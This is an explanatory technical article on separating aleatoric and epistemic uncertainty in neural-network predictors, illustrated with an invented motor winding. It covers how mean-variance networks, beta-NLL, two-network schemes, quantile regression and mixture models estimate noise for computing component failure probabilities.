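# Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in neural-network predictors, and bounds on the failure probability of engineering components

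## Component failure, prediction error and the two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far the true value may lie from a predicted one. Engineers need these estimates when they use a neural network to predict the temperature, stress or load in a machine part, because parts tend to fail when they are unusually hot or heavily loaded, while the network's main output describes the typical value. A prediction can miss for two reasons. The part may behave differently from one hour to the next under conditions that look the same, which is called aleatoric (or aleatory) uncertainty, from the Latin word for dice. The network may also have the typical value wrong, and this possible error is called epistemic uncertainty, from the Greek word for knowledge. Both matter when estimating the probability that the part fails, but in different ways.

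### Regression and the operating limit

Regression estimates a numerical outcome from inputs. For a machine part, the inputs describe its duty state, meaning the load, speed, ambient temperature and other conditions under which it runs. The training data pair past duty states with their measured or computed outcomes. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the formula's outputs are close to the recorded outcomes.

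Closeness needs a yardstick, and the usual one is the average squared difference. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describe the general problem. The learner would like the function with the lowest expected loss over every case that could occur, but can compute the loss only on the examples in hand, so the function it ends up with is an estimate of the best one. With squared differences as the loss, the best possible function gives the mean outcome for each input. One can therefore write an outcome y in duty state x as

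y = f(x) + ε

where f(x) is the true mean in that state and ε is the deviation of one particular hour from the mean. The deviations average zero. Their standard deviation, σ(x), may differ from one duty state to another.

A component counts as failed when its response exceeds the operating limit. Structural engineers express this with a limit-state function, g, which is the limit minus the response. The component survives while g is positive and has failed when g is zero or negative. (For a smoothly varying response such as temperature, it makes no difference whether the exact limit counts as failure.) The failure probability is the probability that g is zero or negative.

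Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, work through the textbook case of a structure whose resistance and load both follow normal distributions. The resistance has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, and the load has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 4. The margin between them has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of √(10² + 4²), or about 10.8. A margin of zero lies 2.79 standard deviations below the mean, a distance engineers call the reliability index. The probability that the load exceeds the resistance and the structure fails is 2.67 in 1,000.

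If the limit is a fixed number, the resistance has no spread, and the calculation reduces to

failure probability = 1 − Φ((limit − mean) / standard deviation)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. The formula follows because a normal response equals its mean plus its standard deviation times a standard normal variable. The response therefore reaches the limit exactly when that variable reaches (limit − mean) / standard deviation.

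### A motor winding

As an example, an invented motor has a copper winding with an operating limit of 155 °C. The outcome of interest is the winding's peak temperature in each hour of running. "Failure" here means only crossing the limit, because real insulation above its rated temperature ages faster but does not burn through at once. The motor runs in three duty states, and the hourly peak follows a normal distribution in each.

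| Share of hours | Mean peak | Noise (standard deviation) | Distance to the limit | Conditional failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 120 °C | 5 °C | 7 standard deviations | about 1 in a trillion |
| 9% | 140 °C | 5 °C | 3 standard deviations | 1.35 in 1,000 |
| 1% | 150 °C | 8 °C | 0.625 standard deviations | 266 in 1,000 |

The last column gives the conditional failure probability, which is the chance of exceeding the limit in one hour of a given state. It rises from almost zero to more than one in four when the mean is 30 °C higher and the noise somewhat larger. The winding's overall failure probability is the average of the three values, weighted by the hours spent in each state. Nearly all of it comes from the state that the winding is in 1% of the time.

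An engineer doesn't know any of these numbers for a real motor. A network has to estimate the means, and with a second output it can also estimate the noise. The formula then treats these estimates as exact.

### Defining the two uncertainties

Suppose that the network predicts 137 °C for the middle state, where the true mean is 140 °C, and that in one hour the winding peaks at 146 °C. The prediction is 9 °C too low. Six of those degrees are the hour's own departure from the mean, and three are the network's error about the mean. With f̂ for the network's function,

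y − f̂(x) = [y − f(x)] + [f(x) − f̂(x)]

Aleatoric uncertainty concerns y − f(x), the scatter in the outcome that remains even with a perfect model and knowledge of the chosen inputs. Engineers often call it noise. Epistemic uncertainty concerns f(x) − f̂(x), the part that comes from limited data or a wrong model. It also applies to the noise estimate, because a network can be wrong about σ(x) as well as the mean. Comparing the prediction with the outcome gives only the total error of 9 °C, not the separate contributions of 6 °C and 3 °C. Over many hours in that state, the typical error would be √(5² + 3²), or about 5.8 °C, and the two contributions can't be recovered from that total alone.

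More data reduces the epistemic part but not the aleatoric part. The average of the measurements in the middle state has a standard error of 0.5 °C after 100 hours and 0.05 °C after 10,000 hours, but the winding temperature still varies by 5 °C. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) point out in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* that a shrinking error bar of this sort reflects less ignorance about a parameter, while the randomness of each single event is unchanged. It is therefore a mistake to describe the shrinkage as a fall in aleatoric uncertainty, as people sometimes do.

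Epistemic uncertainty has several sources, and more data reduces only some of them. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish the error caused by a finite training set from the error caused by choosing a family of functions that does not contain the true one. For example, a straight line fitted to a curved relation stays wrong however many points are added. Haußmann and colleagues also include variation between training runs, since a network trained twice on the same data from different random starts gives two different functions. They also include differences between the conditions of use and those of training.

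A common definition treats epistemic uncertainty as the part that goes away with enough data and aleatoric uncertainty as the rest. It works for the 0.5 °C and the 0.05 °C above, but *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves with a small counterexample that it fails in general. All the training data come from one region of the inputs, where the outcomes are fair coin flips. The prediction concerns a second region, where the outcome equals a hidden bit, 0 or 1, that has no influence on the coin flips. No amount of training data gives any information about the hidden bit, but a single observation in the second region reveals it. The uncertainty is entirely epistemic, since anyone who knew the bit would have none, yet the definition classifies it as aleatoric because more training data cannot reduce it.

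The winding could present the same problem if it had a second cooling duct that should open only under heavy load. Whether the duct opens is a fact about the motor that one hour on a test bench at heavy load would reveal, but ten more years of light-load records would not. Young therefore splits epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data removes and a part that only data from a different region removes. The boundary between the two is gradual in practice. If a small share of the training data comes from the second region, the uncertainty eventually falls, but the number of samples needed grows in proportion to one over that share. If a duty state fills 1% of the hours, it takes about a hundred hours of ordinary logging to get one hour of data on it, and in the winding example most of the failures occur in that state.

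### A property of the world or of the model?

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) give the standard engineering treatment of the distinction in *Aleatory or epistemic?*. They call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it, through more data or a better model, and aleatory if the modeller sees none. The same uncertainty can therefore change its label when the analysis changes. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen write, in a passage that Hüllermeier and Waegeman quote, that the two concepts are unambiguous only if "defined within the confines of a model of analysis".

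Whether an uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Copper wire varies slightly in thickness, and a winding of thinner wire has more resistance and runs hotter. For a manufacturer who sets the rating of a whole product line, the resistance varies randomly from one motor to the next. For a plant engineer who owns one of those motors, the resistance is a fixed value that nobody has measured yet, though it would take only a minute with an ohmmeter. Neither is wrong, because the manufacturer wants the failure probability of a production line and the engineer wants that of a particular machine.

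Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give two reasons for using the labels even though they depend so much on the analyst. The labels show where effort could reduce the uncertainty, and, more importantly in their view, shared ignorance makes separate failures depend on each other. Suppose two standby pumps have the same type of motor. An analyst is 90% sure of the cooling model, under which each motor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of overheating during an emergency run, and gives a 10% probability to a flaw in the model that would put the chance at 91 in 1,000. Each motor then has an overall chance of 1 in 100. Someone who treated all of that uncertainty as random would square this figure and get 1 in 10,000 for the loss of both pumps. The correct answer is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.091², or about 8.3 in 10,000, because any flaw in the model applies to both motors. A backup of the same design therefore protects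 much less against an error in the design calculation than against random failure.

Seismologists have had the same argument. National Academies Press' *Treatment of Uncertainty* reviewed a method for estimating earthquake hazard that required a strict separation of the two kinds. It noted that one can model earthquakes in a region as random events spread evenly over it, or as the product of many individual faults whose positions and stresses are unknown. The fault model contains far more epistemic uncertainty, but because so little is known about the faults, the total uncertainty and the average hazard come out about the same. Any decision that rests on the size of the epistemic part therefore depends on which model is chosen. *Treatment of Uncertainty* also gave the example of a coin toss, where the uncertainty is aleatory before the toss and epistemic afterwards, while the coin is still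 covered, but a rational person would accept the same bets at both moments.

The coin argument is right about a single bet. It has less force when the bettor could pay to look under the hand, or when a hundred bets depend on the same covered coin, as with the two pumps. The panel itself allowed an exception for a project's owner who may have to pay for a retrofit if the estimated hazard rises, and so has reason to care how much the estimate could still change.

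Other engineers hold that some variability is physical and that a good analysis should separate it from ignorance. Li and colleagues attribute aleatory uncertainty to the structure and epistemic uncertainty to the observer, so that engineers are "looking with imperfect glasses at a random reality". In their example of wind load on a building, the gusts are random and the statistical model of them comes from a limited record. A longer record improves the model but does not make the gusts less variable. *Linking Models and Experiments, Volume 2* gives a practical reason for the separation. If reliability means the proportion of systems that will meet a requirement over the long run, the input distributions should describe how the systems actually vary. If an analyst widens those distributions to express doubt, the result is no longer a proportion of systems.

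Haußmann and colleagues accept that a die roll is random only to someone who does not track the die's exact motion. They deny that this is true of radioactive decay, where standard quantum mechanics has no hidden details that a richer model could capture.

If a winding runs at 146 °C in one hour and 138 °C in the next, most of the difference comes from airflow, supply voltage, dirt on the fins and the temperature left over from the previous hour. An engineer could in principle measure all of these, and quantum randomness contributes almost nothing. So for ordinary components, Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen seem right that the line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on which inputs the engineer chooses. But the physical view is still right about something important. Once the inputs are chosen, the share of hours in a given state that pass 155 °C is a frequency that anyone with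 a good enough thermometer could count, and it doesn't depend on the analyst's opinion. Three cases are somewhat hard to fit into this reading.

### A new sensor

In the middle duty state, the winding temperature averages 140 °C, with a noise standard deviation of 5 °C. Suppose that unrecorded changes in cooling airflow contribute a standard deviation of 4 °C, and all other effects together contribute 3 °C. The variances of independent effects add, so the total variance is 16 + 9 = 25, which gives the standard deviation of 5 °C.

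Now the plant installs an airflow sensor and adds its reading to the network's inputs. The motor has not changed, but the noise falls to 3 °C because airflow explains some of the variation that had looked like chance. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give a similar example, in which two overlapping groups of points separate completely once a second input is available, and conclude that the two kinds of uncertainty depend on the setting. *JUCAL (2026)*, which presents a method for calibrating the uncertainty of classifiers, gives a working rule that more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty and more measured features per sample reduce aleatoric uncertainty. However, a function of four inputs takes more data to learn than a function of three, so epistemic uncertainty can grow as the noise falls.

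In an hour of average airflow, the limit is now five standard deviations above the expected temperature, and the chance of crossing it is about 3 in 10 million. In an hour when poor airflow raises the expected temperature to 148 °C, the chance is almost 10 in 1,000. Averaged over all airflows, the hourly chance is still 1.35 in 1,000. The sensor shows which hours are dangerous, but the failure probability falls only if somebody reduces the load in those hours.

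Papers disagree on whether the airflow scatter is aleatoric or epistemic before the sensor is added. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, list missing input features as a source of epistemic uncertainty. In their demonstration, they fit a model to 50 samples from a function of two variables but give it only one of the variables, and they classify the large uncertainty that results as reducible model-form error. Yet they also list dimension reduction, which leaves out inputs too, as a source of aleatory uncertainty. Brando, Serra and colleagues (2023), in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty*, instead interpret a dominant aleatoric part as a sign that the inputs omit relevant variables. These inconsistencies support the claim in ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and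 Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* that popular definitions contradict each other.

Brando and colleagues' usage is more convenient for failure calculations. A network without an airflow input can only model the scatter from airflow as noise, and for that network's inputs the scatter is real, because the winding does get hotter in those hours.

### A deterministic simulation

Engineers often train a network on a computer simulation of a motor instead of a real one, because a detailed thermal simulation may take hours per run and the network gives a result at once. Such a fast replacement for a simulation is called a surrogate. Most simulations are deterministic, so the same inputs give the same temperature every time, apart from rounding errors that rarely matter, and there is no noise to estimate. A network with a noise output will still estimate some, because its predictions do not match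 the training data exactly.

That figure can only reflect misfit or omitted inputs. Hüllermeier and Waegeman discuss an ideal form of the misfit case, in which the relation is deterministic, the data contain no errors and the right function is among the candidates. All the uncertainty is then epistemic and consists of disagreement among the functions that still fit the data. Each new data point either shrinks this set of functions or leaves it unchanged.

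If the surrogate predicts 153 °C for some duty state, with a noise figure of 3 °C, the formula gives 1 − Φ(0.67), a 25% chance of crossing the 155 °C limit. But the simulation gives the same temperature every time it is run at that duty state, so it either always exceeds the limit or never does. The 25% is a degree of belief about which of the two holds, not a forecast that a quarter of the hours will be too hot. One more run would replace it with 0 or 100%.

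Omitted inputs produce variation that looks more like true noise. *Shedding light on uncertainties in machine learning* (Del Corso, Colantonio and Caudai, 2025) describes a rule with three inputs whose output is 1 whenever the third exceeds 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Without the third input, the outputs look like tosses of a fair coin, although the rule is deterministic. In a thermal simulation, the hidden input might be the heat-transfer coefficient of the cooling fins, which the engineer varied between runs but did not give to the network.

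Whether that scatter belongs in a failure probability depends on how the engineer chose the hidden values. If they follow the variation among real motors, the scatter is aleatoric for the surrogate's inputs, as with the unrecorded airflow, and the formula may use it. In simulation studies, however, engineers often spread the values evenly over a wide range so that the surrogate has examples everywhere. The noise figure then reflects the test plan instead of the variation among motors. For example, a coefficient that varies by 5% in production may vary by 20% in the training runs, which makes the noise figure roughly four times too large.

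Nemani and colleagues report that engineers mostly use surrogates as deterministic functions, drawing the uncertain inputs from their distributions and passing each draw through the surrogate. This keeps the real variation in the inputs, where it can be checked, but assumes that the surrogate matches the simulation exactly. Differences between the simulation and real motors add further epistemic uncertainty, which comparing the surrogate with the simulation cannot reveal.

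### Sensor noise

Measurement error adds another kind of scatter to the data. A thermocouple on the winding reports the temperature plus an error that varies from reading to reading. This error appears in the training data and in every comparison between predictions and readings, but it does not affect the winding's actual temperature.

So far the 5 °C of noise in the middle state has stood for real variation in temperature. If the real variation is only 4 °C and the sensor adds 3 °C of noise, the readings still scatter by √(4² + 3²) = 5 °C. The airflow case gave the same sum, but both parts were real temperature variation, whereas here the 3 °C part is only measurement error. A network trained on the readings learns the 5 °C. With the mean at 140 °C, the limit appears to lie three standard deviations away, and the computed chance of exceeding it is 1.35 in 1,000. The winding's own standard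 deviation is 4 °C, which puts the limit 3.75 standard deviations away, so the true chance is about 0.09 in 1,000, roughly a fifteenth of the computed one.

The error is on the safe side as long as the mean lies below the limit, and some engineers will accept it. But it could lead them to reject a sound motor or pay for cooling that the motor does not need. The error is also hard to notice, because checking against new readings from the same sensor will not reveal it. Ranges built from the 5 °C will contain the right share of those readings, which do scatter by 5 °C, but they will be too wide for the next actual temperature.

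Sources classify sensor noise differently. Nemani and colleagues treat it as the typical example of aleatoric uncertainty, since it persists however much data one collects. Del Corso and colleagues also count it as aleatoric but give it a separate term in their equation, where an observed outcome is the sum of the true relation, inherent variability and experimental noise. The course text *TU Delft's Uncertainty Classification* gives the error of a river gauge as an example of a third category, "error". The equation of Del Corso and colleagues is the most useful for failure work because it separates inherent variability from experimental noise, which the calculation has to treat differently. Defining aleatoric uncertainty as scatter in the outcome is sound only if one first specifies whether the outcome is the temperature itself or the sensor reading.

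The readings of a single sensor give only the total variance. Splitting it requires information from outside the regression, such as a calibration certificate or a second sensor at the same spot. If two sensors have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3 °C each, the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of 4.2 °C. Half the variance of that difference is 9 °C², which is the amount to subtract from the total of 25 °C².

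The result of the subtraction is sensitive to the estimate of sensor noise. An uncertainty of 0.5 °C either way in the thermocouple's noise gives a twentyfold range in the chance of failure. If an engineer estimates the noise at 2.5 °C, the process scatter is 4.3 °C and the chance of failure is 0.27 in 1,000. If the estimate is 3.5 °C, the scatter is 3.6 °C and the chance is 0.013 in 1,000.

The full 5 °C is sometimes the right figure. A protective relay that shuts the motor down when the reading passes 155 °C responds to the reading, including sensor error, so an engineer estimating how often the relay will trip should not subtract that error. Noise in the input sensors, unlike noise in the thermocouple, can hide real differences in winding temperature. An inaccurate load gauge, for example, gives the same reading in hours when the actual load, and therefore the winding temperature, differs.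 Those differences belong in the calculation, provided that the gauge in service is as inaccurate as the one that supplied the training data.

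## How a neural network learns the size of the noise

The failure formula uses two numbers for each duty state, the mean temperature and the standard deviation of the noise. A network can learn the mean from examples because every row of the training data includes a measured temperature. A row may record that the winding peaked at 146 °C in a certain hour, but it doesn't include the standard deviation of 5 °C for that state. Grouping similar hours and measuring their spread rarely works, because with several continuous inputs hardly any two hours are alike. The network has to estimate the standard deviation from the differences between its predictions and the measured temperatures.

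### A second output

Nix and Weigend introduced the usual method in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994). They gave a network a second output for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. Because a variance can't be negative, they passed this output through an exponential function. Many later networks use the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), instead. Nix and Weigend also gave the variance its own layer of hidden units, the intermediate quantities that a network computes between its inputs and outputs, because they got worse results without one. Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes note in *Optimal Training of Mean Variance Estimation Neural Networks* (2023) that most modern versions just add an output node.

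Training also needs a loss that penalises a wrong variance. Nix and Weigend assumed that the outcome y in duty state x follows a normal distribution with the network's mean m(x) and variance v(x), and looked for the network under which the recorded outcomes are most probable. Maximising that probability is the same as minimising the sum, over all training points, of

loss = ½ ln v(x) + (y − m(x))² / (2 v(x))

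This is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, without a constant that has no effect on training. If v is fixed and the same everywhere, only the squared error matters, and the method reduces to ordinary regression.

As the predicted variance grows, the logarithmic term of the loss rises and the squared-error term falls. Suppose that the network predicts 140 °C and the winding reaches 146 °C, so that the squared error is 36. A predicted standard deviation of 2 °C gives a loss of 0.69 + 4.50 = 5.19, which is high because the standard deviation is too small for the error. A standard deviation of 20 °C gives 2.996 + 0.045, or about 3.04, almost all of it from the logarithm, which penalises a standard deviation larger than necessary. The loss for this hour is lowest, at 2.29, when the standard deviation is 6 °C, equal to the error.

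With many hours in the same state, the average loss is ½ ln v + E[(y − m)²] / (2v), where E stands for the expected value. Its slope with respect to v is

1/(2v) − E[(y − m)²] / (2v²)

The slope is negative when v is below the expected squared residual (a residual is an outcome minus its prediction) and positive when v is above it. The minimum is therefore at

v = E[(y − m)²]

Although the data contain no noise column, the network can be trained to output a variance because the loss is lowest when that output equals the average squared residual. This is true even if the noise is skewed rather than normally distributed, as long as its variance is finite.

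### Noise plus squared error

The residual is not the noise, though. It is the noise ε plus the network's error about the mean, b = f(x) − m(x). The expected squared residual for a new outcome is then

E[(ε + b)²] = σ² + 2b E[ε] + b² = σ² + b²

The middle term vanishes because the noise averages to zero, so the learned variance is the true noise variance plus the square of the error in the predicted mean. If the winding's true noise has a standard deviation of 5 °C and the network's mean is 4 °C too high or too low, the variance output settles at 25 + 16 = 41, a standard deviation of 6.4 °C.

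Yi and Bessa (2025) prove this in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* and note that it holds whether one network learns both outputs or two networks learn them separately. Nix and Weigend had already described their error bar as the sum of system noise and model misspecification. They trained a network on a recording of a laser's intensity in which the only known noise was a rounding error of at most half a unit, yet the predicted standard deviations ranged from 0.5 to 6.92. The larger values had to be almost entirely model error, so they used the "noise" output to see where the network predicted badly.

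A motor also has real noise, so the variance output gives only the sum of the noise variance and b², the squared error of the mean. An output labelled aleatoric uncertainty therefore includes some epistemic uncertainty whenever the mean is imperfect, which in practice is always. The epistemic part is small if b is small. An error of 1 °C would raise the learned standard deviation only from 5 to 5.1 °C.

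### When the mean fits too well

The derivation assumed an outcome that was not used to train the mean. In practice, the residuals usually come from the same data used to train the mean, and the noise estimate can then be too low rather than too high.

In the simplest model, the mean for a duty state is the average of the hours recorded in it. With only two hours on record, their average tends to lie closer to them than the true mean does. The expected squared residual is therefore half the true variance, 12.5 instead of 25, and the learned noise is about 3.5 °C. The typical error in predicting a third hour is √(25 + 12.5), or 6.1 °C, because the average of two hours is a poor estimate of the true mean. In linear regression with p coefficients and n data points, the expected mean squared training residual is the true variance multiplied by 1 − p/n. Neural networks often have more parameters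 than data points, and one that fits every training point exactly has residuals of zero.

This error understates the risk. With the mean at 140 °C, an estimated noise of 3.5 °C would give about a 1 in 90,000 chance per hour of exceeding 155 °C, when the true chance is 1 in 740.

The collapse even lowers the loss. Yi and Bessa show that, for a single data point, the loss has no minimum at any finite values of the outputs. It keeps falling as the mean approaches the outcome and the variance approaches zero. A network flexible enough to fit isolated training points exactly can collapse in the same way, but not at inputs for which the data contain several different temperatures. Bishop and Quazaz (1996), in *Regression with Input-Dependent Noise*, warned that maximum likelihood gives "highly biased results" when the noise depends on the inputs, and proposed a Bayesian treatment instead.

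The laser network shows the effect on real data. On its training points, 94.9% of the outcomes fell within two predicted standard deviations, close to the 95.4% expected for a normal distribution. On about 24,000 new points, only 88.0% did, and the squared error was about ten times larger than in training.

Nix and Weigend mainly dealt with the shrinkage by splitting the data. They trained the mean on one half and the variance on the squared errors in the other half, which was not used to train the mean. This removes the shrinkage but leaves less data for training the mean. Sluijterman and colleagues recommend penalising large weights, which keeps a function smooth, with separate penalties for the two outputs. The mean temperature may bend sharply with load while the noise hardly changes, so there is no reason to expect one penalty to suit both.

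They tested this on a quadratic curve with noise that grew towards the edges, holding the penalty on the mean fixed. A heavy penalty on the variance made the learned noise constant, and a moderate one let the network recover both the mean and the variance. With a light penalty, the network covered part of the curve with a wide error band instead of fitting it. With no penalty, it did not learn the mean at all. Overfitting can't explain the last two results, because the learned noise was much too large.

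### Why joint training stalls

Training changes the network's weights in small steps, each proportional to the slope of the loss. For the mean output the slope is

(m − y) / v

so the loss divides every error by the predicted variance. Compare two duty states. In the first, the network is off by 1 °C and predicts a variance of 1. In the second it is off by 10 °C and, having matched its variance to its errors, predicts 100. Under a plain squared-error loss the second state would pull on the mean ten times as hard as the first. Here it pulls a tenth as hard. The state that most needs correcting gets the least correction, its errors stay large, and the variance output goes on reporting them as noise.

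Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues demonstrated this in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2022) on an easy problem, a sine wave of height 0.4 with noise of only 0.01. ("Heteroscedastic" means that the noise varies with the inputs.) A network trained on squared error fitted the wave in 100,000 updates, but one trained on the Gaussian likelihood still missed part of it after 10 million. By then the loss weighted points in the badly fitted part as if they were about a hundred times rarer in the data than they were.

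Sluijterman and colleagues give a second explanation, that the loss has several local minima. In their example, 100 points scatter around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another 100 scatter around 5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The model has a separate variance for each group but only one mean for both. The loss has one minimum with the mean near 2 and a large variance for the second group, and another with the mean near 5 and a large variance for the first group. The second minimum is lower, but training that starts with the mean near 2 will stay there.

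Dividing by the variance is right when one duty state really is noisier than another, because the noisier readings give less information about the mean and should count for less. This weighting is standard advice in classical statistics, and in large samples no other consistent estimator is more precise. The weighting does harm when the variance reflects a poor fit instead of noise, as every variance does early in training. In a simple simulated task, predicting how an object slides along a line, Seitzer and colleagues found that the points the network had down-weighted as noisy were the most important ones, because they recorded the physical interactions. The network could down-weight the winding's 150 °C state in the same way, although that state has most of the failures in only 1% of the hours.

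### Warm-up, reweighting and separate networks

Nix and Weigend knew of the problem and trained the network in three phases. They first fitted the mean with a constant variance, then held the mean fixed while fitting the variance, and finally adjusted both together. They tested the method on a synthetic curve with known noise, using 1,000 training points and 100,000 new points. After the third phase, 67.0% of the new outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, against 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact normal distribution. The third phase also reduced the squared error of the predicted mean from 0.593 to 0.570 of the outcomes' total variance, compared with 0.563 for the true curve.

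Later users mostly dropped the first phase. Sluijterman and colleagues restored it and found that this fixed the sine-wave failure. They also found no substantial difference between freezing the mean after this warm-up and continuing to train both outputs.

Seitzer and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their beta-NLL multiplies each point's loss by v^β, where β is a number between 0 and 1, and treats that factor as a constant when computing slopes. The slope for the mean becomes

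(m − y) / v^(1−β)

With β = 0 this is the original loss, and with β = 1 the mean trains as it would on squared error. At β = 0.5, which Seitzer and colleagues suggest as a starting point, the loss divides errors by the standard deviation, so the two duty states above, with errors of 1 °C and 10 °C, would affect the mean's training equally. The best variance for a given mean is still the expected squared residual, so the learned noise still includes the squared error of the mean. The reweighting helps only by making that error smaller.

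On the sliding-object task, β = 0.5 cut the typical error of the predicted mean from 0.0192 to 0.0064, slightly below the 0.0068 of a network trained on squared error alone. But when the task was to estimate distances in photographs of rooms, β = 0.5 made the mean a little more accurate but gave a worse likelihood than the original loss. On twelve standard regression data sets, networks trained on squared error alone predicted the mean at least as accurately as every other method.

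A third remedy uses two networks. Yi and Bessa call their version VeBNN, for variance estimation Bayesian neural network, and train it in steps that they describe as cooperative:

1. One network learns the mean by squared error.
2. A second, usually much smaller, network learns the variance from the squared residuals of the first.
3. A Bayesian neural network, which keeps many plausible sets of weights instead of one, relearns the mean with the variance held fixed. The spread among its predictions serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

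Steps 2 and 3 can then repeat. A better estimate of the mean leaves smaller errors in the residuals, and a better estimate of the variance helps the next fit of the mean give more weight to the less noisy data. Yi and Bessa found that the results settled within two rounds in their experiments, but they don't prove that each round must improve on the last.

The second step has a loss of its own. If the mean is right and the noise is normal, the squared residual r equals σ² times the square of a standard normal variable. Such a quantity follows a gamma distribution, a family of curves for positive numbers, here with shape ½ and rate 1/(2σ²). The variance network outputs a shape α and a rate λ and minimises

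ln Γ(α) − α ln λ − (α − 1) ln r + λ r

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The slope with respect to λ is r − α/λ, which averages zero when α/λ equals the mean squared residual. Yi and Bessa use α/λ as the noise variance. The target is therefore the same as with the Gaussian loss, but the slopes no longer contain a division by the squared variance, and training is more stable.

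The gamma loss can't undo overfitting in the first step. Yi and Bessa's procedure uses all the training data in every step, without exchanging halves of the data as Nix and Weigend do, and in one run the first network overfitted the noise. Further rounds corrected this. Yi and Bessa also cite Sluijterman and colleagues as evidence that training the two outputs together is significantly worse than training them apart. That overstates the finding, which concerned joint training without learning the mean first. Much of the benefit of separate networks may come from starting with a decent estimate of the mean.

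### Noise that isn't normal

A correct variance gives a correct failure probability only if the assumed shape of the noise is also correct. Suppose that the winding's hourly peak in the middle state never falls below 135 °C, and that its excess above that floor follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 °C. The mean peak is still 140 °C and the standard deviation 5 °C, so a perfectly trained two-output network would output the same figures as before. The formula would again give a 1.35 in 1,000 chance of passing 155 °C, but the true chance is e⁻⁴, or 18 in 1,000.

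Quantile regression avoids assuming a shape. A quantile is a value that a stated share of outcomes stays below, and a network can learn one directly with the pinball loss. For a share τ and a predicted quantile q, the loss is

τ (y − q) if the outcome is above q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if it is below

With τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 for each degree by which the outcome y exceeds the prediction q, and 0.05 for each degree by which it falls short. As q increases, the expected loss changes at a rate of (1 − τ) P(y < q) − τ P(y > q). This rate is zero when P(y < q) = τ, so the expected loss is lowest when 95% of outcomes fall below q. In the example, that value of q is 150.0 °C, whereas a normal distribution with the same mean and variance gives 148.2 °C.

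The network's output is itself an upper prediction bound, so no further formula is needed to compute one. Quantile regression does assume that the quantile varies smoothly enough with the inputs for data from neighbouring duty states to help estimate it. It also needs outcomes both above and below q. Twenty hours in a state contain on average one hour above the 95% quantile, and a 99.9% quantile would need thousands of hours. Quantiles trained separately can cross, putting the 95% line below the 90% line, which is impossible for true quantiles. A flexible network can also overfit a quantile, just as it can overfit a mean.

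Another option keeps the normal distribution but changes the training score. *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) describes networks that Rasp and Lerch trained in 2018 on the continuous ranked probability score, which equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all values of τ. Under this score, the penalty for a large miss grows roughly in proportion to its size rather than its square, so a few odd readings have less influence. Replacing the normal distribution with Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails, also reduces the effect of large misses. Seitzer and colleagues found that Student's t models generally reached better likelihoods than beta-NLL, though mostly with less accurate means.

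None of these single-peaked curves suits noise with two peaks. For example, a cooling fan might fail to start in one hour out of ten without anyone recording it. The winding's peak temperature averages 138 °C with the fan running and 150 °C without it, with a standard deviation of 3 °C in both cases. Over all hours, the mean is 139.2 °C and the standard deviation is 4.7 °C. A normal curve with these values gives a 0.37 in 1,000 chance of exceeding 155 °C. The true chance is 4.8 in 1,000, almost all of it from the hours without the fan.

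A mixture density network, which Bishop introduced in 1994, can represent this. It outputs several normal curves and a weight for each:

p(y | x) = π₁(x) N(y; m₁(x), v₁(x)) + … + π_K(x) N(y; m_K(x), v_K(x))

N(y; m, v) is the normal density with mean m and variance v, and the weights π are positive and add up to 1. The loss is the negative logarithm of the weighted sum of densities. The engineer chooses K, the number of densities. Two are enough for the fan, and several overlapping ones can approximate a skewed distribution. The failure probability is the weighted average of the failure probabilities under each density.

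A mixture requires more data than a single curve, as Nix and Weigend pointed out when they chose the simpler method. It is also more likely to collapse, because one curve can shrink onto a single training point while the others cover the rest. Yi and Bessa combined a two-curve mixture with their own training steps on a toy problem with two peaks. At the input they examined, the predicted means and noise levels closely matched the true ones. This was a single test under favourable conditions, since they knew the right number of peaks beforehand.

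### Tests against known noise

The true noise is unknown in most data sets, so a good likelihood on them can't show that the noise estimate is right. Testing the estimate requires data whose noise the experimenters added themselves or measured by repeating the same conditions many times.

In *DeepUQ*, Nevin, Ćiprijanović and Nord (2024) added the noise themselves in two tasks, fitting a straight line and summing the brightness of the pixels in each of a set of small simulated galaxy images. They put the noise on either the inputs or the outputs, at three levels, which gave twelve experiments. Noise on the inputs resembles the inaccurate load gauge of the previous section, and one can calculate its effect on the output. Each image had 1,024 pixels, and the combined size of independent errors grows with the square root of their number, so the error in the sum was 32 times the error in one pixel.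 They compared deep ensembles of ten two-output networks, trained with beta-NLL, with evidential regression, in which one network predicts a distribution over possible means and variances.

The estimated noise rose with the true noise in every case, but it was often the wrong size. Nevin and colleagues called an estimate calibrated if the true value lay within one standard deviation of the average estimate, using the standard deviation of the estimates over the test set. Seven of the twelve ensemble experiments and two of the twelve evidential ones met this criterion. Both methods did worst on images with noisy pixels, especially at the highest noise level. The criterion favours a method whose estimates vary widely over one that is consistently a little off, so the counts don't measure how large the errors were. But the estimates were often wrong even though the noise was normal and constant,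 which is the easiest kind to learn, and the line-fitting networks had 90,000 training points.

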